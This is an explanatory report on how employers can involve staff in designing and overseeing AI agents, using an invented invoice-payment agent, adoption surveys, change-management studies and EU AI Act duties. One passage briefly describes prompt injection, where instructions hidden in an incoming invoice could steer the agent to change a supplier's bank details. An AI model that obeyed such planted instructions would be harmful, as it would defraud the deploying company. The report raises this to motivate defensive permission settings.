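# Involving staff in the design and oversight of AI agents at work

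## AI agents at work and the ways staff can be involved

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out the steps towards a goal someone has given it. It does this through other systems, such as a mailbox, a ledger or a customer database. Organisations increasingly give agents tasks that staff used to do, and rely on those staff to notice when something goes wrong. Staff involvement means helping to shape this change beforehand and overseeing the agent afterwards. Much of the relevant research concerns older automation or other kinds of organisational change, because agents are still new to most workplaces.

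### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A clerk can ask a chatbot whether the tax on an invoice looks right, but she then has to enter the payment in the ledger herself. An AI agent can also enter the payment. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and use of tools. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats these steps until the task is finished or a person has to step in. In the guide's example, an agent handles an expense claim by transcribing photographs of receipts, extracting the amounts and vendors, sorting the expenses into categories and submitting them. If the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again, even though nobody scripted that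 step.

Suppose a company uses an agent in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers. The company is the agent's deployer, and another firm built it. The agent processes 400 invoices a day. It reads each one, finds the matching purchase order and delivery record, charges the cost to a budget and queues a payment. A member of staff must sign before any money leaves the bank.

The agent handles 2% of the 400 daily invoices wrongly, or eight a day. A supplier sends the same bill twice under slightly different numbers, and the agent queues both for payment. A delivery arrives ten boxes short, and the agent queues the full amount. These are silent failures, errors that trigger no alarm and look like finished work. If the clerk had been using a chatbot, she would have had each invoice in front of her as she typed it in and might have noticed the problem, but with the agent she sees a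 completed payment and a space for her signature. If one person reviews all 400 invoices in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each and comes across a faulty one about once an hour.

Besides requiring a signature, the deployer can adjust other parts of the agent's setup. Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can use and the environment it runs in, and treats each as a possible point of oversight. In Anthropic's own products, users can set an action to be always allowed, allowed only with approval, or blocked. The invented company might let the agent read purchase orders freely, require approval for payments and block any change to a supplier's bank details. Blocking those changes would be sensible because invoices come from outside the company, and an attacker can hide instructions to the model in a document, a technique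 known as prompt injection.

Anthropic acknowledges that when a task calls for dozens of approvals, users sometimes stop paying attention to them. Its coding agent therefore shows the whole plan at the start, so that the user approves a strategy instead of every step. This would probably do little for accounts payable, because the plan is much the same for all 400 invoices and the errors are in the details of individual invoices.

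### How many staff work with AI, and with agents

Surveys agree fairly well on how many people use AI at work, once you account for frequency. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, which tracks a random sample of US employees, found that in August 2026 16% used AI daily, about 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults that summer and found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least monthly, which falls between Gallup's last two figures.

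Official statistics are similar. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% of workers said in March that they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks. Of those users, 24% had used it every day in the previous week, or about 13% of all workers. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found in May and June 2026 that 55% of working people used AI for work or education.

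Businesses report less AI use than workers do. In June, 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees told the ONS that they used AI. The ONS suggests that some employees use AI tools on their own and that their firms don't count this as adoption. In the US, 24.6% of all businesses reported using AI in late September and early October, according to Census Bureau data in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a web page by the consultancy Kent Applied. The share was much higher among firms with 250 or more employees, at 40.7%, according to Willison's (2026) chart of the same survey in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

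Most AI use at work helps people with their own tasks. Gallup found in the second quarter of 2026 that 51% of AI users wrote or edited with it, while 16% used it for automation. Gallup's November article, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing since they took up AI, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of US firms that use AI used it only to assist with existing tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones.

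Agents are much harder to count. The US official surveys do not separate them from other AI, and the remaining estimates are far apart:

- The consultancy BCG (2026) surveyed close to 12,000 staff in more than a dozen markets. Thirty per cent said their organisation had integrated agents into its workflows, up from 13% a year earlier, and another 50% reported experiments or pilots.
- Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27%. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.
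- The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found agents at 7% of the businesses that used AI. Since only 16% used any, that is about 1% of all businesses.

Part of the gap comes from who answered. The consultancies' samples lean towards organisations already interested in AI, and a respondent at a company of 50,000 people can truthfully report using an agent even if only one department has used it. The British study gives every small firm equal weight. Its figure for AI use of any kind, 16%, is also so far below the ONS figure that its fieldwork may well be older.

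None of these numbers measures how many people work beside an agent. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) comes closest, though its questions did not name agents. Of 1,106 employed US adults surveyed in July 2026, 20% said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Respondents also used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, but the survey cannot show whether that was because the outputs were good or because the checking was light.

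### Who directs the agent, who reviews it and who lives with it

At the invented company, a finance manager directs the agent. She writes its instructions, sets its permissions and chooses which suppliers' invoices it handles. The clerks who sign the payments review its work. This makes them overseers, meaning staff whom the deployer expects to notice and correct an agent's failures, whether or not their job titles mention it. The number of overseers is probably growing, since around half of BCG's respondents said they spent more time than before reviewing and correcting AI output or managing AI. Signing the payments gives the clerks this role formally, but they also need time, information and the authority to refuse if their oversight is to be effective.

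The agent also changes the work of people who never use it. Warehouse staff used to ring accounts to say when missing boxes would arrive, but now the agent reads whatever they entered in the delivery record. Supplier helpline staff have to explain late payments without being able to see why they are late. Former invoice clerks have moved to other work or left. A project team can easily overlook all these people because none of them has a login.

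For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management. They observe that the person who deals with an AI system may not have chosen how autonomous it is, may not benefit from it and may not bear formal responsibility for it. Doctors in the study used AI as an assistant and kept the final decision. Bankers had to explain loan refusals to customers when an automated underwriting system had made the decision. Much of the software was for scheduling or underwriting and may not count as an agent in the sense used here. The interviews show that some workers are in these positions, but the sample is too small to show how many.

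### Two kinds of disengagement

An overseer can fail in two different ways. Attentional disengagement is when a reviewer still carries out reviews but stops actively scrutinising the work. Motivational disengagement is when a worker stops putting effort and care into the job, for example out of fear, resentment or indifference.

Suppose Joan and Peter each review a day's 400 invoices, eight of them faulty. Joan likes the agent and wants the project to succeed. But for months nearly everything on her screen has been correct, and she now skims from the total to the signature box. She spots three of the faulty invoices and sends them back. Peter believes the company bought the agent to get rid of his colleagues. He reads closely and spots seven, but he sends back only three because his supervisor complained about the backlog last time. He signs the other four, thinking the company deserves the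 consequences.

Five bad payments go out whether Joan or Peter reviews the invoices, and the log of returned invoices looks the same for both. But Joan's catch rate, the share of faulty items that she identifies, is 38%, while Peter's is 88%. Shorter review sessions might help Joan notice duplicate bills, and a vote on the choice of agent might have settled Peter's grievance, but neither remedy would solve the other reviewer's problem.

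The two are independent, but one can lead to the other. After a year of signing things he knows to be wrong, Peter may well stop reading them.

### Degrees of involvement

"We involved the staff" can describe anything from an email to a veto. The usual terms differ in who makes the decision.

| Degree | For the invoice agent | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Management tells the clerks which agent it has chosen, when it starts and what will happen to their jobs | Management |
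| Consultation | Management asks the clerks or their representatives for views before it decides, and answers them | Management, after hearing and answering the views |
| Joint design | Clerks and technical staff work out together which invoices the agent handles and what the review screen shows | The group settles the details within limits set by management, which usually keeps final approval |
| Co-determination | The company needs the staff representatives' agreement before it can, say, record how fast each clerk signs | Management and representatives together, since the law lets the representatives refuse |
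| Collective bargaining | A union and the company negotiate staffing, pay and training around the agent | Both sides, by agreement |

In some countries, the representatives come from a works council, a body elected by the staff of a workplace that has legal rights to information, consultation and sometimes co-determination. National law determines which of these degrees of involvement staff can insist on.

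The table only loosely ranks the degrees of involvement by how much influence staff have. Joint design can give clerks great influence over the review screen but none over whether the company buys an agent. Co-determination may let staff veto monitoring but give them no say in anything else. A single project can also mix several degrees. For example, staff might bargain over pay, jointly design the screen and only be told the price. The degree also depends on timing. If a company signs the contract in March and asks staff for their views in April, it has only informed them about the purchase, even if it calls the meeting a consultation.

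Many staff do not even receive clear information about AI at work. Gallup found in August 2026 that 49% of US employees said their organisation had integrated AI, while 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. Even if all of that 26% worked for organisations that had integrated AI, nearly half the staff of those organisations would not have been told of a clear plan. BCG found that only a third of frontline employees considered their leaders' communication about AI clear.

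### Two reasons for involving staff, and where they part

One reason to involve staff is that they know the work. An experienced clerk knows which supplier always bills before it delivers, and that "10 units" on a certain form means ten boxes. The purchase order contains none of this, so neither the agent's vendor nor the finance manager is likely to think of it. The other reason is that the agent affects staff directly. They may lose tasks or jobs, work under closer monitoring, or take the blame for a payment that the agent prepared.

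Employers can involve staff because of what they know or because the agent affects them. Both reasons often favour meeting with the same clerks, but they can also favour inviting different people. A clerk who retires in the spring after twenty years in the department is the best source on odd suppliers but has almost nothing at stake. A warehouse trainee may know little about invoices but spend the next decade entering records for the agent to read. Management can pick the three best clerks itself if it is only after their knowledge. But if the reason is the agent's effects, everyone affected has a claim to be heard, and it makes sense for them to choose their own representatives.

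The two reasons for involving staff, their knowledge and their stake in the outcome, also support giving them different amounts of power. Consultation or joint design is enough to collect what staff know, and management can ignore advice it finds poor. Staff whose jobs are at risk have reason to want more than a chance to be heard, which points towards co-determination or bargaining. That reason would hold even if they had nothing useful to teach the designers.

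A deployer that wants only its staff's knowledge may still have to give them some power. Clerks who expect the agent to replace them have little reason to explain the odd suppliers to it. BCG found that involving people in developing ideas for AI is among the practices associated with both better business results and a better employee experience. However, this is an association in survey answers collected by a firm that advises companies on AI, and asking people for ideas is much less than giving them a say over their jobs.

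## Planning the change: what research on organisational change recommends

Few managers get much practice at introducing something like the invoice agent. Rousseau and ten Have (2022) compare a manager who oversees two or three organisational changes a year with an orthopaedic surgeon who performs a dozen operations a week. The surgeon soon learns which techniques work, but the manager may wait years for a result, and by then the company has usually changed in other ways too. Managers therefore have good reason to plan from research, even though most of it predates AI agents and concerns mergers, relocations, hospital reforms and factory work.

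### What the popular models rest on

Managers who look for advice usually find a list of steps. The best-known list comes from John Kotter, a professor of leadership at Harvard. Kotter tells managers to create a sense of urgency, form a guiding coalition, develop a vision, communicate it, involve employees in making plans, secure short-term wins, use those wins to make further changes, and build the result into the organisation's structures.

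Stouten, Rousseau and De Cremer (2018), in *Successful Organizational Change*, compared seven popular change models, including Kotter's, with the research literature. They searched two databases for work published since 1990, kept about 80 articles, and added earlier reviews and general research on topics such as goal setting. They found a direct evaluation only of Kotter's model, so they judged the models' steps one at a time. Some steps have good support, but nobody really knows whether a whole sequence works better than its parts.

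People who sell these models often say that 70% of change programmes fail. Hughes (2011), in *Do 70 Per Cent of All Organizational Change Initiatives Really Fail?*, traced five published versions of the figure and found no valid and reliable evidence behind any of them. The management writers Hammer and Champy, an early source, had called their range of 50 to 70% an "unscientific estimate". Stouten and colleagues cite similar figures from surveys. Executives reportedly believe that only one planned change in three succeeds, and 38% of respondents to a British survey said that change had led to high performance. But these are opinions about very different projects, and each respondent decides what counts as success.

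A deployer therefore has no reliable base rate to plan from, but it can write down in advance what would count as failure for its own project. Otherwise, if the invoice agent halves processing costs but doubles the number of wrong payments, the finance manager and the auditor could honestly disagree about whether it worked.

### Ten steps for the invoice agent

Stouten and colleagues derive ten steps of their own from the research. The last column of the table below summarises their account of the evidence. Most of the steps can overlap or repeat.

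| Step | For the invoice agent | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the problem | Find out where invoices get stuck before choosing a product | Strong |
| Check readiness | Ask how the last new system went and how stretched the clerks are now | Fairly good, though researchers measure readiness inconsistently |
| Choose measures with evidence behind them | Combine the agent with training and revised duties | Good for combinations, much of it from healthcare |
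| Prepare leaders at every level | Show team leaders what the agent gets wrong before clerks ask them | Good for competence and trust, inconclusive on particular skills |
| Explain the aim | Tell clerks why the company wants the agent and what they may lose | Strong for explaining reasons, weak on what makes a vision compelling |
| Work through trusted colleagues | Train the clerk whom the others already ask for help | One controlled experiment and several network studies |
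| Support people through the change | Set goals, leave time to learn, let clerks take part and decide fairly | Strong for goals, learning and fairness, mixed for participation |
| Experiment on a small scale | Start with one group of suppliers | Promising, largely from individual cases |
| Measure progress | Track what clerks have learned as well as what the agent costs | Strong, mainly from research on feedback |
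| Make it routine | Put the new checks into job descriptions and induction | Thin but favourable |

Stouten and colleagues recommend first collecting facts about the problem from several sources, including employees and customers. This step is easy to skip because a vendor's demonstration has often already persuaded managers that they need an agent. Suppose suppliers complain of late payment, and management assumes that the clerks type too slowly. The clerks know that most of the delay comes from department heads, who take nine days to approve a purchase. An agent would enter the invoices in seconds, but the approvals would still take nine days. Employees also react better to a change that looks planned and has reasons they find meaningful.

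The reviewers found no research support for Kotter's first step, creating urgency, particularly as a substitute for diagnosis. Urgency can make people fearful and rigid, and they tend to reject impossible goals or cut corners to reach them. In accounts payable, for example, if the finance director announces that the backlog must be cleared by Christmas, a clerk can help most quickly by signing without reading.

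In the review, readiness has three parts: the organisation's record with earlier changes, the strain staff are already under, and the ability of its leaders. For example, clerks who had to work every weekend in March because of last year's new ledger system will remember it when the company introduces an AI agent. The company might do better to fix the ledger system first, or at least to say what it will do differently this time.

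Unusually good evidence supports explaining decisions to staff. Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), whose figures Stouten and colleagues report, found employees 43% less likely to retaliate against or resist a decision when someone explained it. But an unclear or unreasonable explanation can leave people feeling less fairly treated than no explanation at all. "We are on a journey to become an AI-first finance function" is probably inadequate in this way. A more specific explanation gives people something they can check, such as "Two of the six clerks retire next year, we do not plan to replace them, and the agent is meant to take over the routine matching."

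It also matters who promotes the change. In a controlled experiment by Lam and Schaubroeck, training the opinion leaders in a group of peers as agents of change worked better than training people picked at random. Stouten and colleagues found only qualitative case studies on the guiding coalition that Kotter and others recommend. A committee of senior people may still be useful, but a company with limited time has better evidence for winning over opinion leaders among its staff.

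The evidence for combining measures comes largely from healthcare. A review of 66 trials of ways to improve diabetes care found that combining strategies improved both patients' results and clinicians' adherence. The same reasoning applies to the invoice agent, because a new tool alone leaves the old targets and habits in place. Stouten (2025), in a shorter version of the advice, notes that existing policies may conflict with the new practice. For example, a rule that clerks must clear the queue by five o'clock may conflict with a new requirement to read every invoice closely.

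Progress measures can mislead in the same way. Early savings may come from cutting training, and Stouten and colleagues suggest measuring learning and implementation before outcomes. For the first month, the company could count how many clerks can explain why the agent matched an invoice to a particular order, and measure the saving per invoice later. Staff are also more likely to care about a measure that reflects their own work than about a financial one.

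### The pyjama factory

The classic evidence for letting staff take part in change is a 1947 experiment at the Harwood pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia. Lester Coch, the personnel manager, and John French, a psychologist who had studied under Kurt Lewin, published it in 1948 as *Overcoming Resistance to Change*. Harwood often changed its workers' jobs, and output usually fell afterwards. Coch and French wanted to know whether involving workers in the changes would prevent this.

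They compared groups whose jobs and piece rates (payments per unit of output) were changing:

- The control group, 18 workers who pressed pyjamas, heard in a meeting that competition required a new method and a new rate. They could ask questions.
- A group of 13 folders received a fuller explanation and chose representatives to help design the new job and set its rate.
- Two more groups, of eight and seven workers, took part in the design as whole groups.

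Output in the control group dropped and barely recovered. The pressers quarrelled with the supervisor and the methods engineer, held back production and filed grievances about the rate. Three of the 18 (17%) left within 40 days. The group with representatives was producing 61 units an hour after two weeks, against a standard of 60. In the groups where everyone took part, output dipped slightly on the first day and then rose. French later put the gain at about 15% over the level before the change, as quoted by Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen (2017) in *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research*.

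Coch and French had scattered the pressers around the factory after 32 days. Two and a half months later, they brought the remaining 13 together for another new job, this time with full participation, and the group quickly reached its target. That makes it harder to attribute the first result to the pressers' characters. It doesn't rule out other causes, because five people, perhaps the angriest, had gone by then and the second job was different.

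The numbers are also very small. In the first 40 days, three of the 18 pressers left and none of the 28 workers in the participating groups did. If the three departures had been random among all 46 workers, all three would have been pressers about one time in 19.

The groups also differed in ways other than participation. Desmond and Wilson (2018), in *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change*, point out that the pressers already had a reputation for limiting their output, and that Lewin had written about it. The pressers did different work from the folders and heard a duller explanation. The participating groups, by contrast, were shown two garments and told that the one made in 1947 sold for half the price of the one made in 1946. Bartlem and Locke (1981), in *The Coch and French Study*, argued that such differences, including how fair the new pay rates seemed, could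 explain the results at least as well as participation could.

There is also reason to doubt the price story. Desmond and Wilson note that US consumer prices rose by 17% between June 1946 and March 1947, and they argue that a union official would have challenged the claim. The workers had recently voted for the International Ladies Garment Workers Union, which had the right to negotiate their piece rates from the end of 1946. William Gomberg, the head of the union's engineering section, later wrote that the union did not know about the experiment. Alfred Marrow, who ran Harwood, agreed that there had been no announcement but doubted that the union was uninformed. They also disagreed about a stoppage at the factory, which Gomberg connected with the tension over rates and Marrow called a quarrel inside the union.

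The workers' say was limited as well. Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen conclude that the workers influenced methods and means, but management and the researchers had already fixed the goal of higher efficiency. An accounts department could easily repeat this by asking six clerks to design the review screen after management has decided that each of them will check 400 invoices a day. The clerks would have good reason to feel used, and a workshop with individual clerks would be a poor substitute for talking to a union that bargains over their workload.

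### How much participation can be expected to achieve

Later studies found smaller effects. French, Israel and Ås repeated the idea in a Norwegian shoe factory (*An Experiment on Participation in a Norwegian Factory*, 1960) and found no reliable difference in output between groups that took part in decisions and groups that did not. Attitudes improved somewhat, mainly among workers who thought it legitimate for them to have a say. Desmond and Wilson record that this time the union knew about the study. They suggest that the replications attracted less attention than the original because they gave its hypothesis less support.

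In *Participation's Effects on Performance and Satisfaction*, Wagner (1994) examined existing reviews and concluded that participation has statistically reliable effects on performance and satisfaction, but that on average they are small enough to raise doubts about their practical importance. Stouten and colleagues describe participation's effects on commitment to a change as inconsistent, and more likely to be favourable where people consider the procedure fair.

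A laboratory experiment, *Ceding control* (Mellizo, Carpenter and Matthews, 2017), had more encouraging results. It randomly assigned participants to be managers or workers in small firms that earned money through real effort. In some firms the manager chose the pay scheme, and in others the workers voted on it. Output was 7 to 12 percentage points higher where workers voted. Random assignment avoids most of the problems with the Harwood study, so the effect is probably real in that setting. But these workers decided their own pay scheme outright, which is far more say than most consultation offers, and nobody's career depended on the result.

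A deployer should expect participation to produce a small average gain in output, possibly none, and should treat Harwood's 15% as a lucky case. The effect may vary a lot around that average. Being asked about the colour of a button should do less for a clerk than a vote on how the company will assess her. These studies also all measured output or attitudes. An overseer who signs more invoices an hour can easily catch fewer errors, so even a well-established effect on output would not show how participation affects the catch rate.

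The main reasons to involve the clerks in the invoice project, then, are their knowledge and what they could lose. If a clerk's advice prevented one duplicate payment of £30,000, the saving would pay for many hours of meetings, even if the meetings made no one work faster.

### When staff would lose by helping

Management can ask for what staff know and still not get it. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) shows this among football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. The researchers invented a way to waste less artificial leather when cutting the pieces of a ball, and gave it to a random selection of firms. Nearly all of the firms would have profited from it, but after 15 months few were using it.

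The cutters had a reason to dislike the new method. Most firms paid them by the piece, so they gained nothing from saving leather, and the method slowed them down, at least at first. Some resisted by telling the owners that the technology was no good. The owners seldom cut leather themselves and had little other information to judge it by.

In a second experiment, the researchers offered one cutter and one printer in some of these firms a single payment of about a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the technology. The payment was small for the firm, but adoption rose significantly. Because the researchers assigned the offer at random, this is some of the best evidence that pay can decide whether staff help or hinder a new technology. However, it comes from one industry with piece rates, and the payment went to people whose jobs were not obviously at risk.

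Salaried clerks face a similar problem. Suppose the finance manager asks Peter, who distrusts the project, whether the agent can be trusted with invoices from building firms. If Peter says yes, he may be helping to abolish his job. If he says no, the manager can't tell whether he is protecting the company or himself, so even an honest warning carries less weight. Such worries are common. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) cites a 2026 Software Finder report in which 53% of workers worried that AI tools would make their role feel less necessary.

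A promise on jobs can remove part of that motive, provided that it covers the losses people actually expect. "AI will not replace you" covers very little, since a company can keep a clerk and still cut her hours or move her to a worse post. For the invoice agent, a usable commitment might have these parts:

- Nobody in accounts payable loses a job or basic pay because of the agent for a stated period, say two years.
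- Anyone whose tasks disappear has first claim on retraining and on suitable vacancies at the same grade.
- Slower work during the first three months, including time spent returning faulty invoices, does not count against anyone's bonus or appraisal.
- Clerks who help to test the agent receive time or pay for it, whatever their verdict on it.

The last part deliberately differs from the Pakistani payment. Atkin and colleagues could reward people for mastering the cutting method because they already knew it worked. Nobody yet knows whether the invoice agent works, and a bonus for a successful launch would give the testers a reason to keep quiet about its faults, as would fear of losing their jobs.

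No study here has tested such a package for AI agents. The closest support comes from the football experiment and from Stouten and colleagues' finding that people accept change more readily when the organisation offsets their losses. Some employers have made such promises in technology projects, as the US health provider Kaiser Permanente did in an agreement with its unions.

Staff also need to trust the company making a promise. Stan mentions the syrup maker Torani, which has gone 103 years without a layoff. That record would give its staff reason to believe that a new system threatens nobody's job. The same promise would not help a company that dismissed a tenth of its office staff last spring. A signed agreement, with dates and someone outside management who can enforce it, would help more than warmer wording. If the company intends to cut posts, it should say so. Stouten and colleagues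 note that employees often experience change as a violation of what they believe their employer owes them. A false reassurance now would make the next project harder.

### Job cuts that employers took back

Employers that cut jobs before they know how well an AI system works may have to reverse the cuts. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice system to answer calls. The Finance Sector Union took the case to the national workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank reversed the decision, apologised and admitted that it had been wrong to assess the jobs as redundant.

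Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again. Klarna had shrunk largely by not replacing people who left, so it was changing its approach more than bringing back staff it had dismissed.

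The bank's error is more instructive for planning, because the staff answering the phones knew how many calls were coming in. A proper diagnosis would have included asking them, and would probably have taken less time than the dispute.

Two cases cannot show how common this is. Stan reports a finding by the research firm Forrester that 55% of employers regret laying off workers for AI. Forrester also expects employers to quietly reverse half of all layoffs attributed to AI, with the jobs returning offshore or at much lower wages. The first figure measures opinion and the second is a forecast, so neither gives the share of AI layoffs that has failed. If the forecast is right, most of the people who lost their jobs won't benefit from the reversal. The employer may not recover what it lost either, because new clerks in another country, however able, won't know what the previous clerks knew,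 such as which supplier bills before it delivers.

The evidence on successful roll-outs is even weaker. BCG's survey found only an association, and Stan's examples of voluntary measures, such as the software company Superhuman letting teams choose their own tools, have no comparison group.

### Is there time for this?

Managers may accept all of this and still object that AI is changing too fast for staff to be involved. By the time a working group agrees on a review screen, the vendor may have released two new models and a competitor may have automated its whole department. Participation does take time, and a company that is losing customers may not have enough of it.

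Stouten and colleagues found hardly any evidence on how fast an organisation should make a change, and the popular models contradict one another. Judson, a management consultant, recommends preparing slowly and then implementing quickly. Michael Beer of Harvard would base the pace on management's readiness and the resources available. Kotter wants urgency but allows one or two years for the first short-term wins, and an AI agent may have changed several times by then.

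But how long participation takes depends on how big the change is. At Harwood, groups helped to redesign a single job and were back at their old output within days. In 1962 Harwood bought Weldon, a failing competitor, and tried to change how managers, supervisors and workers dealt with one another throughout the company, while engineers it brought in modernised production. Productivity was falling by the middle of the first year, and Weldon did not approach Harwood's performance until the end of 1963. Redesigning the clerks' review of invoices is much closer to the job redesign at Harwood than to the changes at Weldon.

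Leaving staff out can also slow change down. The football makers held no consultation meetings, yet they left a profitable technology mostly unused for 15 months. Giving two people a month's pay eased the problem.

The company could spend several weeks agreeing with the clerks on terms for the invoice agent that should hold for any model: what happens to their jobs, which payments always need a signature, how many invoices one person reviews, and who may stop the agent. When the vendor updates the model, two or three clerks could spend a morning running old invoices through it, including ones that the previous version got wrong. They would need the authority to delay the update. This arrangement is untested, but it addresses the complaint about speed without making staff renegotiate everything each quarter.

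Some of these findings should apply fairly well to AI. Whatever the technology, people's reactions to a decision depend partly on whether the reasons make sense, whether they are treated with respect and whether they lose pay by cooperating. Advice that assumes the change will end is more doubtful. Lewin's influential model has three phases: unfreezing old habits, moving to new ones and refreezing them. The tenth step in the table likewise aims to make new practices routine. Stouten and colleagues cite a study in which committed employees took up a practice once it was routine, even if they had not supported it at first. If an agent changes every few months, new practices may never become routine, or they may continue after the facts they were based on have changed. A clerk who learned in January that the agent misreads handwritten delivery notes may still be checking them in June, when the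 new version reads handwriting well but has begun to confuse two currencies.

Babalola and colleagues (2016), whose study Stouten and colleagues discuss, reasoned that constant change leaves employees uncertain because it has no clear beginning or end. Their results suggest that managers may need to keep reassuring employees. A team leader who explained the agent well at the launch will have to explain it again after each major update.

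The advice to run small trials needs the most adjustment for AI agents. A pilot of an ordinary ledger system is a good guide to how that system will work a year later, but a pilot of the invoice agent tests one version of a model, with one set of instructions, on one month's invoices. If the vendor replaces the model before the full launch, the company still knows what its clerks found confusing and how long a review took, but it has to measure the 2% error rate again.

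## Legal duties to inform and consult staff

Whether an employer must tell staff about an AI agent depends mainly on the country and on whether the agent collects information about staff. EU law requires little of a company if its agent only pays suppliers, but much more if the agent also scores the company's clerks. Germany and France give staff representatives stronger rights in both cases. Britain and the United States leave most of this to contracts and union bargaining.

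### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's general law on AI. Most of its duties concern systems it classes as high-risk, including AI for recruiting, promoting, dismissing and monitoring staff. The main rule on informing workers is Article 26(7). Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to it (Springlex, 2024).

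Article 26(7) imposes a limited duty. It sets no minimum notice period, does not list what the notice must contain and gives nobody a right to a reply. It refers to EU and national rules on informing workers for the procedure, where those apply. In a country with weak rules, an employer could probably comply by emailing staff on Friday about a system that starts on Monday.

Older law fills part of the gap, because the AI Act leaves existing duties to inform and consult staff in place, as the European Commission's *Recital 92* confirms. The most important duty comes from a 2002 directive, which requires consultation on decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. Each country chose whether to apply the directive to businesses with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. The consultation must come early enough for representatives to study the plan and prepare.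 An invoice agent that takes over most of the accounts department's work could well count as a substantial change in a firm of 60 people, but management at a bank with 20,000 staff could more easily argue that it doesn't.

Article 26(2), as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires deployers of high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Peter has the competence but lacks the support, because his supervisor complained about the backlog when he sent invoices back. The article does not specify how much time a reviewer needs for each item, or exactly what she must have the authority to do.

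Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, applies to AI systems at every level of risk. Under its original wording, quoted in the European Commission's *Article 4*, employers had to take measures to ensure "to their best extent" that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, weakened this duty. Employers must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

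This leaves employers considerable freedom. According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, they need no standard course, certificate or AI officer. They do have to consider the risks of the particular system in the setting where it is used, so a general video about chatbots would not be enough for the invoice agent. The regulator also advises them to keep records of what they did, because it thinks a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if harm results.

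The July amendment also postponed the 2 August 2026 start of the duties on high-risk systems. As the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes on its page *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, the amendment did not postpone the rule that people must be able to tell when they are dealing directly with an AI system. That rule matters here if the agent emails the warehouse about missing boxes.

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from | The invoice agent | The same agent if it scores clerks |
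|---|---|---|---|
| Support the AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, in its weaker form since 27 July 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Make it clear to people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Yes, for the vendor, if the agent writes to people | Yes, on the same condition |
| Appoint competent overseers with authority and support (Article 26(2)) | 2 December 2027 | No | Yes |
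| Inform workers and their representatives beforehand (Article 26(7)) | 2 December 2027 | No | Yes |

Some employers will be exempt from the last two duties for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system that was already on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, this exemption extends to every unit of the same type and model, so if a vendor sells its first scoring agent in November 2027, a company that buys an identical one in 2029 is exempt too. AI agents rarely stay identical for two years, so many should lose the exemption quickly. However, the amendment does not settle whether replacing the AI model in an otherwise unchanged product is a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

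Once Article 26 applies, an employer that breaks it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two. This fine does not cover breaches of Article 4, so each country decides the penalty for those. Workers can complain to the national authority, but Article 26(7) gives them no way to stop a system their employer introduced without telling them.

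### Whether the invoice agent is high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, does not include paying suppliers. The agent may change the clerks' work completely and still fall outside the list, because the classification depends on what a system is for, not how many jobs it affects.

Suppose the vendor adds a screen that ranks the clerks by how fast they sign and how many invoices they send back. Annex III covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of people at work, so it covers the ranking. A Swedish union lawyer notes in OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) that there is an exception for systems that do not significantly influence a human task, for instance because they only prepare it. The company might argue that the ranking only prepares the annual appraisal, but this would probably fail because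 the Act withdraws the exception from any system that profiles people, and EU data protection law counts the automated evaluation of someone's performance at work as profiling.

The finance manager could also create a high-risk system herself by feeding the agent's logs into an AI model and asking it to rank her staff. Under Article 25, a deployer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one takes on the duties of a provider, the company that develops or sells the system. Those duties include risk management and technical documentation, which few finance departments could handle. From 2 December 2027, when these rules start to apply to such systems, the original vendor will have to give the new provider information and technical access. The vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and most vendors will presumably put that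 in the contract.

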